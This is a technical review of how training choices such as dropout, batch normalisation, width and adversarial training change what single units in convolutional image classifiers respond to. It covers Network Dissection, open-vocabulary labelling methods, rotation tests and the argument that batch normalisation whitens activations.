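# How adversarial training, dropout and normalisation change what single units in an image classifier respond to

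## Units, training choices and the senses of "interpretable"

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "beach" or "tabby cat". Most research on the inner parts of these programs has used convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through a stack of layers. A current textbook chapter, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes them as a cornerstone of computer vision, alongside the newer vision transformer.

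Each layer contains a few dozen to a few thousand units, and each unit responds more strongly to some pictures than to others. Some units respond to things a person can name, such as beds or stripes, while others respond to mixtures that have no name. The training method partly determines which kind a network ends up with, but its makers usually choose that method for other reasons, such as getting better results on new pictures, training faster, or resisting deliberate attempts to fool the network.

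### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolutional layer receives a stack of grids of numbers. For the first layer these are the red, green and blue values of the picture, and for later layers they are the output of the layer before. The layer also holds a set of kernels, small blocks of weights that training adjusts. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the computation as a sliding sum. The kernel moves across the input, and at each position the layer multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products. With several input grids, the kernel has one slice for each, and the layer adds the results together. For output channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$:

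$$z_k[i,j] = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_k[c,u,v]\; x[c,\,i+u,\,j+v]$$

Here $c$ indexes the input grids, $u$ and $v$ index the cells of the kernel, and $b_k$ is a constant that the network also learns. Most of these networks then replace negative values with zero, a step called ReLU.

A 3 × 3 kernel fits into a 4 × 4 grid at four positions, so the output is a 2 × 2 grid. A layer that turns two input grids into three output grids with kernels of that size needs 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 weights. A fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every input, would need 384. Using the same weights at every position reduces the number needed and also means that each kernel detects the same pattern anywhere in the picture.

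A unit is one output channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer, as in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018). A convolutional unit produces a grid of numbers for each picture, called its activation map. High values mark the places where the picture matches the unit's pattern. The map is coarser than the picture, so Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, enlarge it to the picture's resolution before comparing the two. A fully connected neuron produces a single number with no location. Researchers can also get one number from a convolutional unit by averaging its map, as Morcos and colleagues do.

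### Changing the training and keeping the architecture

The architecture of a network is its list of layers, the number of units in each and the connections between them. The weights start at random values. Training then adjusts them to reduce a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

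where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x$ for a picture from the training data $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ for its correct class. Two networks with the same architecture can finish with very different weights, and their units can then respond to different things.

Some of that difference is chance. Zhou and colleagues' baseline was an AlexNet, a 2012 architecture with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on 2.4 million photographs from 205 classes of scene. They also trained one variant without dropout, another with batch normalisation, and three repeats of the baseline from new random weights. The repeats show how much networks differ when the training method stays the same, and an effect of dropout or batch normalisation has to be larger than that.

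Studies in this literature tend to use the same few datasets and architectures. ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 object classes, Places365 has 1.6 million in 365 scene classes, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 tiny images in ten classes. The usual architectures are AlexNet and the deeper VGG, GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet, which date from 2014 to 2016.

Width, the number of units in a layer, is part of the architecture, but researchers study it alongside the training choices because it is just as easy to vary. Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768. They also removed the fully connected layers and linked the average of each map directly to the class scores, so their wide network differs from the standard AlexNet in more than width. Widening a layer takes much more computation, because tripling its units triples its weights, and tripling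 the units in the layer below as well multiplies its weights by nine.

### Dropout

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but worse on new ones. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout switches off each hidden unit (any unit between the input and the final scores) with probability 0.5. A unit therefore cannot depend on particular other units to correct its mistakes, because any of them may be missing. After training, all units stay on and their outgoing weights are halved, because twice as many units are active as the average during training.

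For a fully connected layer, *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives the formula

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} * a(\mathbf{W}^T\mathbf{x}), \qquad r_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

where $a$ is the nonlinear step, such as ReLU, and $\mathbf{r}$ is a fresh random list of zeros and ones that multiplies the outputs one by one. In this formula $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. Elsewhere it is often the probability of dropping one, so "dropout of 0.2" can mean two quite different things.

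Convolutional layers need a different version of dropout. Neighbouring values in an activation map tend to be nearly equal, because neighbouring parts of a photograph look alike. If dropout deletes one value, the value beside it still provides almost the same information and training signal. Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014) argue in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks* that dropout then does little more than lower the learning rate. Their alternative, SpatialDropout, makes one random decision per map and either keeps or deletes the whole map. For a layer with 256 maps of 13 × 13 values, it makes 256 random decisions instead of 43,264.

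*Don't ignore Dropout in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2019) calls the same method channel dropout and justifies it by reasoning that, if each channel represents one feature, deleting a channel removes that feature from the whole image, so later layers have to rely on the remaining features. However, it notes that one channel may detect different features at different locations.

Zhou and colleagues removed dropout from AlexNet's fully connected layers but counted interpretable units in the convolutional layers below. Removing dropout could therefore affect those units only indirectly, through the gradients passed back from the fully connected layers during training.

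### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, set out to speed up training. Their diagnosis was that each layer has to keep readjusting, because the numbers it receives shift whenever the layers below it change. Their remedy gives every channel a stable mean and spread. Training proceeds in small batches of pictures, and for each channel the method computes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of that channel's values over the batch. It then rescales each value $x$ in two steps:

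$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$, one pair per channel. If a channel has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, the first step turns a value of 10 into 3, and the second step, with $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, turns that 3 into 5. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, the second step would return the original 10, so the method does not restrict what the layer can express.

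In a convolutional layer, batch normalisation computes each channel's mean and variance over every position in the map and every picture in the batch. A batch of 32 pictures and a 13 × 13 map supply 5,408 values for each channel. The operation comes just before the nonlinear step and treats each channel separately. Ioffe and Szegedy considered full whitening, which would also remove the correlations between channels, but it required too much computation.

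Once training ends, batch normalisation uses fixed averages instead of batch statistics. It then multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, which the preceding convolution could do with its own weights and biases. A network without batch normalisation could therefore compute exactly the same function, given suitable weights. If batch normalisation changes what units respond to, it does so by leading training to different weights.

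### Adversarial training

A change to a picture too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training counters this by training the network on such altered pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

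The inner part looks for the change $\delta$, within an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that raises the loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Without the inner maximum, this is the ordinary training formula.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, handles the inner search. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the picture back if it has strayed outside the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues limited the largest change to any single value (an L∞ limit). Much of the work on units limits the overall length of the change instead, the square root of the sum of all squared changes (an L2 limit). A step of size $\alpha$ is then

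$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\rVert_2}\right)$$

where $\Pi$ is the pulling back. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, used an L2 limit of 3, a step size of 0.5 and 7 steps. Seven steps in a straight line would cover 3.5, so the search can reach the limit with a little to spare. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a change of length 3 spread evenly comes to about two levels out of 255 in each colour value. Concentrated in one place, it would turn three black pixels white.

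The search follows the gradient of the loss and may miss the worst possible change. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. The procedure is also slow because each weight update requires seven extra gradient computations.

A robust network is one trained adversarially, and a standard network is one with the same architecture trained in the ordinary way. Chen and colleagues compared robust and standard versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They trained the robust networks themselves but downloaded pretrained standard ones, so the networks in each pair may also differ in minor details of training.

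### Input gradients and feature visualisation

The gradient that PGD follows also serves as a way of inspecting a network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score $S_c$ of a class $c$ and computed its derivative with respect to the picture $I$, at a particular picture $I_0$:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

This input gradient has one number for each colour value in the picture, which is how fast the score would rise if that value rose slightly. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network, and one can display it as an image. The same computation works for the activation of any unit, or for the loss, whose gradient PGD uses.

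Feature visualisation, as described in *Feature Visualization* (2017), starts from random noise and repeatedly uses the gradient to change the pixels so that a chosen unit responds more strongly. Without further constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that excites the unit. Researchers therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, or restrict the search to images that a separate model considers realistic. The finished image depends on these constraints as well as on the unit.

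The simpler alternative is to look at natural exemplars, the pictures in a dataset that activate the unit most. These are real photographs, but they can also mislead, because whatever excites the unit usually appears alongside other things. Researchers can use each method to check the other. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, a single optimised image suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied optimised images suggested fur, and the exemplars included a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

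### Six senses of "interpretable"

Researchers have called units interpretable for at least six different reasons.

- Concept alignment is how well the image regions that most activate a unit match the regions people labelled with one concept; a unit whose overlap score passes a fixed threshold is a concept detector.
- Axis alignment is the property that meaningful directions in a layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit, coincide with single units.
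- Class selectivity is how much more a unit responds to its favourite class than to the other classes.
- Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients that follow features people can see.
- A unit may carry one feature or several unrelated ones, in which case it is polysemantic; superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has units, is one possible cause.
- A unit is predictable if people who have seen some of the images that activate it can tell which new images will do so.

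A single unit can score well on concept alignment but badly on class selectivity. For example, a unit in a network that sorts outdoor scenes might have an activation map that is high wherever there is sky. Its map covers the regions people labelled "sky", so its concept alignment is high, but nearly every class contains sky, so its class selectivity is low. If its average activation were 0.9 for beaches and 0.6 across the other classes, its selectivity would be 0.2 on the 0 to 1 scale used by Morcos and colleagues, who divide the difference between the two averages by their sum.

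Suppose the unit also responds to bicycle wheels. Wheels cover so little of the dataset that the unit's match with sky stays above the threshold, but the unit is polysemantic, and someone who has seen only its sky pictures will wrongly predict its response to a bicycle. Its input gradient might look like noise whether or not it responds to wheels, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to pixels, while an activation map describes the response to the picture as it is. A rotation of the activation space could also blend this unit's output with those of the other units in its layer. If the next layer reversed the rotation, every class score would stay the same, but sky would no longer have its own unit.

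We therefore have to ask which training choice changes which of these six properties, and whether accuracy changes too. If accuracy stays the same, the training choice is the obvious explanation for a change in the units, but if accuracy also changes, the units may differ partly because the classifier is better or worse.

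## Counting units that match a labelled concept

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an automatic score for how closely each convolutional unit in a network matches a labelled concept. Earlier researchers had asked people to look at the images that activated each unit most strongly and write down what they had in common, which takes too long for a network with thousands of units. The paper also used the score to compare networks with and without dropout, batch normalisation and extra width, so any bias in the score also affects those comparisons.

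### The labelled pictures

The method needs pictures in which someone has marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one, which they named Broden, for "broadly and densely labelled". It covers 1,197 concepts, divided into 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. (These figures add up to 1,376, presumably because some words fall into more than one category.)

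Most labels mark individual pixels, although a scene or texture label covers the whole picture. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left", and left out any concept with fewer than ten pictures. A colour still appears in far more pictures than a scene does, with an average of 59,250 compared with 38.

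### From activation map to score

The procedure first runs every picture in Broden through the network and records each unit's activation maps. For each unit $k$, it then finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed across all locations in all pictures. In conv5, the fifth and last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a map has 13 × 13 = 169 locations, so on average fewer than one location per picture exceeds the threshold. Because each unit has its own threshold, multiplying all of a unit's activations by the same positive number doesn't change its score.

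Next, the procedure enlarges each map to the picture's resolution by interpolating between neighbouring values. The pixels that reach the threshold form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ for picture $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels that people labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

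The numerator counts the pixels that are in both sets, and the denominator counts those in at least one. Both sums include only pictures that have labels in the same category as $c$. Otherwise a chair unit would score lower for responding to a chair in a picture where nobody had labelled the objects. A unit is a concept detector if its IoU with at least one concept exceeds 0.04, and it is labelled only with the concept that has the highest IoU.

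Suppose the whole collection were 20 pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, or about a million pixels. A unit's mask would cover 0.5% of them, or about 5,000. If the concept covers 8,000 pixels and overlaps the mask on 600, the union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 600 = 12,400 pixels and the IoU is 600/12,400 = 0.048. This is just above the cutoff of 0.04, so the unit counts as matching the concept. It would not count if the overlap were 500 pixels, because the IoU would then be exactly 0.04 and a unit has to exceed the cutoff.

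In this example the unit's mask overlaps the concept 15 times as much as a randomly placed mask of the same size would (about 40 pixels), even though 88% of the unit's mask lies outside the concept. The examples that Bau and colleagues chose for the project's website range from 0.058, for a train unit in a VGG-16, to 0.293, for a train unit in a ResNet-152.

Ordinary units score lower. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reports an average best score of 0.05 in the last layer of a ResNet-18, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Many units therefore lie close to the cut-off, and a small change in scores can move many of them across it. Bau and colleagues report that using a different cut-off changes the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

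The fixed size of the mask also limits which concepts can have detectors. The IoU cannot be higher than the smaller of the mask's and the concept's areas divided by the larger. When the mask covers $\tau$ = 0.5% of the pixels, a concept can pass the 0.04 threshold only if it covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of them, so a unit that responded perfectly to something filling a fifth of every picture would not count as a detector.

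### Total detectors, unique detectors and their ratio

There are three ways to turn the scores into a figure for a whole layer. Total detectors is the number of units that pass the cut-off. Unique detectors is the number of different concepts among their labels, so five units labelled "dog" add five to the total and one to the unique count. The ratio divides unique detectors by the number of units in the layer. Two invented networks show how the choice matters:

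| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 256 | 512 |
| Total detectors | 150 | 140 |
| Unique detectors | 60 | 90 |
| Unique detectors per unit | 23% | 18% |

Network A has more detectors in total and a higher ratio, but network B covers 50% more concepts. The ranking of real networks also depends on the measure. Among the architectures that Zhou and colleagues tested, ResNet had the most unique detectors but VGG had the highest ratio. The last convolutional layer of their ResNet has 2,048 units, compared with 512 in VGG. Zhou and colleagues preferred the unique count because it reflects the variety of concepts in a layer, but they acknowledged that it may favour large networks.

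Adding dropout or batch normalisation does not change the number of units in a layer, so the ratio and the unique count always agree in those comparisons. The total number of units that match a concept can still differ from them. If a training method led several units to respond to the same concept, the unique count would fall while the total stayed the same.

### The check against human raters

Bau and colleagues checked the labels that Network Dissection gave to units in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. For an earlier study, people had written short descriptions of the image patches that most activated each unit. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk confirmed these descriptions for 194 of the 256 units in conv5. For those units, raters then saw 15 pictures with the most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases were the human descriptions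 and others were the Network Dissection labels.

| Layer | Units with a confirmed description | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of Network Dissection's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels are most reliable in conv5, the layer that most comparisons between training methods use, but even there reliability depends on the type of concept. Zhou and colleagues report 75% approval for labels on object units but only 39% for labels on texture units, where human descriptions reached 96%. The 39% is a rough figure because there were only 23 texture units, but a change in the number of texture detectors still deserves less trust than a change in the number of object detectors. Sometimes the label and the human description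 differ but are both reasonable, as with one conv4 unit that the method labelled "crosswalk" and people described as "horizontal lines".

The test also could not detect labels that were too broad, because raters saw only the pictures that activated a unit most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that such a test measures only recall, which here means the share of strongly activating pictures that contain the concept. In its example, a unit that responds to pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, but it is too broad because the bear, monkey and flamingo do not activate the unit. The IoU, here counted over whole pictures, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

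Oikarinen and colleagues then ran two checks on 18 ways of scoring labels, to see whether each score falls when a concept becomes much too narrow or much too broad. Only five passed both, including IoU. So IoU, the score Network Dissection uses, is sounder than the human test that Bau and colleagues used to validate it. Neither the score nor the human test shows whether people who know a unit's label could predict its response to a new picture.

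### Hard cases

Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of unit that the method misses. A unit might respond to the corner of a room, which has no label in Broden. Another might respond only to the legs of wooden stools. If these made up 3% of the pixels labelled "chair", a unit that marked exactly those pixels would score only 0.03 for "chair". A person looking at the pictures would call either unit interpretable, but the method would not count them. The enlarged map may also be a few pixels out of place, which matters most for small objects.

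A concept can also be spread over several units. Network Dissection scores units one at a time, so it misses a concept that several units detect together if each unit alone matches it poorly. Bau and colleagues expected such groups to be common, because earlier studies had often found that a concept corresponds to a combination of units. A fall in the count could therefore mean that the network no longer represents some concepts, or that it now represents them across several units.

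The opposite error, a match that means little, can occur when the labelled pictures differ too much from the network's training data. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) tested a ResNet-50 trained only to classify bird species on labelled pictures of everyday scenes. The strongest activations of some units matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328 and "car" with 0.22. These scores are far above 0.04, but the network cannot be using the units to recognise pool tables or cars, because its task involves only birds.

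The labels also depend on the 0.5% threshold. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% and found that looser thresholds turned many units into detectors of colours, textures and large regions. Two units respond to paintings and to horses at 0.5%, but the best label for both at looser settings is "brown". Part of the reason is that a 4% mask removes the upper limit on a concept's size, so common colours that were too widespread to pass at 0.5% can now pass. A threshold stricter than 0.5% misses some objects.

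A strict threshold also ignores nearly everything else a unit does. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched each range for the best-matching logical combination of concepts, such as "cat OR dog". This technique comes from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020). The weakest activations nearly always received labels such as "black OR blue OR grey". Untrained networks produced the same kind of label in every range, so La Rosa and colleagues treat these labels as defaults that appear when the search finds no real match. Some of the colour units that Zhou and colleagues found at loose thresholds may also be the result of default labels.

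The middle activation ranges were more informative. One unit responded to streets throughout, in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose, while another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the strongest activations. Both figures depend on subjective judgements about which concepts are related, but the gap is large. A unit can appear to detect a single concept because the method uses only its strongest activations, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that a layer with few detectors may be easier to interpret at lower activations.

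### Labelling with an open vocabulary

Most recent work has tried to remove the fixed list of concepts. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the human labels with CLIP, a model that was trained on captioned pictures and can score how well any text fits any picture. The method scores a large set of unlabelled pictures against the 20,000 most common English words and records how strongly each picture activates a given unit. It then picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations on the 100 pictures that activate it most. The method labels five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection takes more than four hours.

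Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on output units, where the right answer is known because each unit stands for one class. They used a ResNet-18 trained on 365 scene classes, 267 of which have names that also appear in Broden. With Broden's concepts as the vocabulary for both methods, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58% of the units for those 267 classes and Network Dissection 44%.

A larger vocabulary helps with missing and over-specific concepts, but CLIP-Dissect loses information about location because it averages each activation map into one number. As a result, its labels can name the objects that usually have a pattern instead of the pattern itself. It labelled a unit in the first layer "zebra" when the unit probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater" when the concept was closer to blue. Weaker activations also remain a problem. Labels tended to fit the top 0.1% of pictures,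 but many pictures within the top 1% or 5% were only loosely related to the labels.

La Rosa and Gilpin kept the location and the IoU score, but replaced the human labellers with a segmentation model that marks the pixels belonging to any concept the user types in. They again looked at five ranges of activation. On a ResNet-18 with 512 units, the average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones. Only 56% of the concepts found with the two sets of masks agreed in that range. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others arose because the units responded to visual patterns that neither vocabulary had a word for. A user who notices that a concept is missing can add it and run the search again, as La Rosa and Gilpin did with "shop window".

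*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) automated that step. A language model proposes a new label based on the labels tried so far and their scores. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the label's score is the unit's average activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best three labels. For one unit, the search started from labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the winning label for 25% of units was not in the starting list of 1,000 ImageNet classes, which gives some idea of how much a fixed vocabulary can miss.

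The starting list still affects what the search finds. In a robust ResNet-50, the search missed a feature related to graduation clothes because it began from unrelated classes. Zaigrajew and colleagues also note that the method may explore only one of the concepts a polysemantic unit responds to, and that it needs a generator that can draw the concept, which may not exist for medical or satellite images. For specialised images, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses a version of CLIP built for skin lesions.

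It is harder to say which method gives the best labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.95 for LINE and 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. AUC is roughly the chance that a generated picture of the labelled concept activates the unit more than a control picture does. It is also one of the scores that failed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a correlation test over a whole dataset, without generated pictures, and LINE also came first overall on that test.

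Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, ran a similar correlation test with human raters. The raters made mistakes about 13% of the time. For a concept that appears in one picture out of 1,000, that would produce about 130 false sightings per 1,000 pictures, so the researchers combined several ratings of each picture with an estimate from a model. The best labels overall came from Linear Explanations, a 2024 method that describes a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", ahead of the newer methods based on language models. The 2025 study came before LINE, and Zaigrajew and colleagues did not include Linear Explanations in their comparison.

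Even with better labels, counting interpretable units requires a cut-off, because a labelling method gives every unit its best label even if none fits. Oikarinen and Weng chose theirs by asking evaluators whether labels matched each unit's ten most activating pictures, which again measures only recall. By that standard, 70% of units in their ResNet-18 and 78% in their ResNet-50 are interpretable. These percentages are not comparable with Network Dissection's counts, which depend on location and a fixed vocabulary. The experiments with LINE, CLIP-Dissect and open-vocabulary segmentation compared ways of labelling the same networks, and did not repeat the 2017 comparisons of networks trained with and without dropout or batch normalisation.

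## Axis alignment and batch normalisation

A layer with 256 units has a 256-dimensional activation space, and each unit is one of infinitely many directions in it. In an axis-aligned layer, the meaningful directions are those of single units. A layer can lose this alignment without losing any information, and Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation has this effect.

### A two-unit example

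Suppose a layer has just two units, one with activation $b$ that responds to beds and one with activation $l$ that responds to lamps. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

$$u_1 = \frac{b+l}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{l-b}{\sqrt2}$$

A picture with only a bed ($b=1$, $l=0$) now produces the values 0.71 and −0.71, and a picture with only a lamp produces 0.71 and 0.71. The first new unit responds equally to beds and lamps, while the second goes up for lamps and down for beds. Neither unit can be labelled simply "bed" or "lamp" any more, but together they still separate the two pictures as well as before.

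The next layer can undo the rotation by changing its weights. If the score for "bedroom" was $2b + l$, the weights 2.12 on $u_1$ and −0.71 on $u_2$ give the same score for every picture. For the picture with only a bed, they give 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

This works only if the rotation comes after ReLU. If ReLU came after the rotation, it would set negative values of $u_2$ to zero. The next layer would then receive the same input for a picture with $b=1$ and $l=0$ as for one with $b=0.7$ and $l=0.3$, because $u_1$ is 0.71 for both.

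### The rotation test

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2013 that single units in the upper layers of a network were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. If that were right, rotating a layer would change which concepts it matches but not how many. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on the 205 scene classes of Places205. They applied a random rotation to the layer's output and scored the 256 new directions as if they were units. Each new direction mixes all 256 units, with weights typically about 1/16 in magnitude. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original.

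Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer part of the way, and the number of detectors fell further as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both networks, but it fell more in the Places365 network, which started with more.

Looking only at the pictures that activate a unit or a direction most strongly can hide the difference between the two. For one rotated direction, these pictures suggested a consistent head detector, but Zhou and colleagues found that its IoU for heads over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Szegedy and colleagues relied on such pictures, which may be why they saw no difference between units and random directions.

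The 80% figure may overstate how special the units are, because many of them score close to the cut-off. The test also compares the units only with random directions, and a carefully chosen set of axes might match more concepts than the units.

The rotation need not cost any accuracy. If $f(x)$ is the output of conv5, $g$ is the rest of the network and $Q$ is the rotation, then

$$g(Q^TQf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

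because $Q^TQ$ is the identity. A network whose upper part begins by undoing the rotation gives the same class scores for every picture.

Zhou and colleagues also checked that later layers can be trained on the output of a rotated layer. They froze an AlexNet trained on Places365, which had an accuracy of 50.3%, up to the pooling step after conv5 and retrained the three fully connected layers from random weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9% when these layers received the original output and to 51.7% when they received a randomly rotated version.

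Two networks can therefore be almost equally accurate even if one has five times as many unique detectors in a layer as the other. We cannot infer from accuracy how many of a network's units match a concept, and a network does not need axis-aligned concepts to classify well. However, the researchers inserted these rotations after training, so the test does not show that ordinary training would ever produce a layer like the rotated one.

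### The same network under different training conditions

To compare training methods, Bau and colleagues counted the detectors in conv5 of the baseline AlexNet and its variants. They trained the baseline for 300,000 batches of 256 pictures, or about 32 passes through Places205.

| Variant | Change from the baseline | Accuracy | Detectors in conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeats | New random starting weights | 50.0% each | Similar number |
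| No dropout | Dropout removed from the fully connected layers | 49.2% | Fewer for objects, more for textures |
| Batch normalisation | Added at all five convolutional layers | 50.5% | Markedly fewer |

The network with batch normalisation was the most accurate of the variants, so poor classification does not explain its loss of detectors. Different starting weights are also an unlikely explanation, because three repeats of the baseline had similar numbers of detectors. But Bau and colleagues report only one network with batch normalisation, and repeats of the baseline cannot show how much such networks vary. They give the size of the fall only in a chart and say that batch normalisation "seems to" reduce interpretability.

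*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) is the closest thing to a replication, though it involved three of the same researchers and used a different measure. It found that deleting single units from an AlexNet did less harm to accuracy on individual classes when batch normalisation had been added. Other papers treat the effect as established. *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (2021), for example, cites the 2017 paper for the claim that batch normalisation reduces interpretability, and divides out each channel's learned scale before interpreting the channel.

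### Does batch normalisation let the axes rotate?

Bau and colleagues offered an explanation, which they described as an intuition. It has three premises:

1. Batch normalisation "whitens" the activations of each layer.
2. Whitening makes it easy for the network to rotate a layer's axes during training.
3. Rotation destroys axis alignment.

The rotation test supports the last premise, at least for large random rotations. The claim about whitening is wrong if we take it literally, because batch normalisation leaves the correlations between channels in place. Suppose two channels have variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.8. The first step of batch normalisation changes their covariance matrix as follows:

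$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 4.8\\ 4.8 & 9\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Whitening would also turn the two values of 0.8 into zeros. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same point by proving that the derivative of one channel's normalised output with respect to any other channel's input is zero. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) found that correlations between channels in a ResNet-18 were still fairly strong after batch normalisation. In a second ResNet-18, trained on pictures of skin lesions, many of the correlations were close to 1.

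The missing step matters because only full whitening makes every set of axes equivalent. Whitened activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, so they stay white after any rotation. Rotating the two normalised channels above by 45 degrees changes their variances to 1.8 and 0.2. Batch normalisation would then rescale the two new channels by different amounts, so it does not treat the rotated axes like the original ones.

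A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. If one unit's activations are typically a hundred times as large as another's, an equal mixture of the two is almost a copy of the larger one. Giving them the same scale makes it easier to form a mixture that reflects both. This might help training drift away from axis alignment, but the 2017 experiment did not measure any such drift.

Network Dissection sets a separate threshold for each unit, so rescaling or shifting a unit's activations cannot directly remove a detector. Any loss of detectors must therefore happen during training. For the same reason, dividing out the learned scale afterwards, as *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* does, cannot restore any alignment the network has lost.

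ReLU also poses a problem for the second premise, because it acts on each unit separately whether or not the network uses batch normalisation. In the two-unit example, if ReLU followed the rotation, the next layer could no longer undo the rotation. Rotating the axes before ReLU would usually change the function the network computes, so the network could not rotate them freely.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested how strongly the nonlinear step determines the axes in small autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Bird applied the nonlinear step along directions that did not coincide with the units. In one network with a 24-unit layer, for example, it acted along 48 directions. Bird then swept a cone through the activation space and measured the share of activation vectors inside it at each angle. After training, the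 share peaked around the directions of the nonlinear step and not around the units. These peaks were absent before training.

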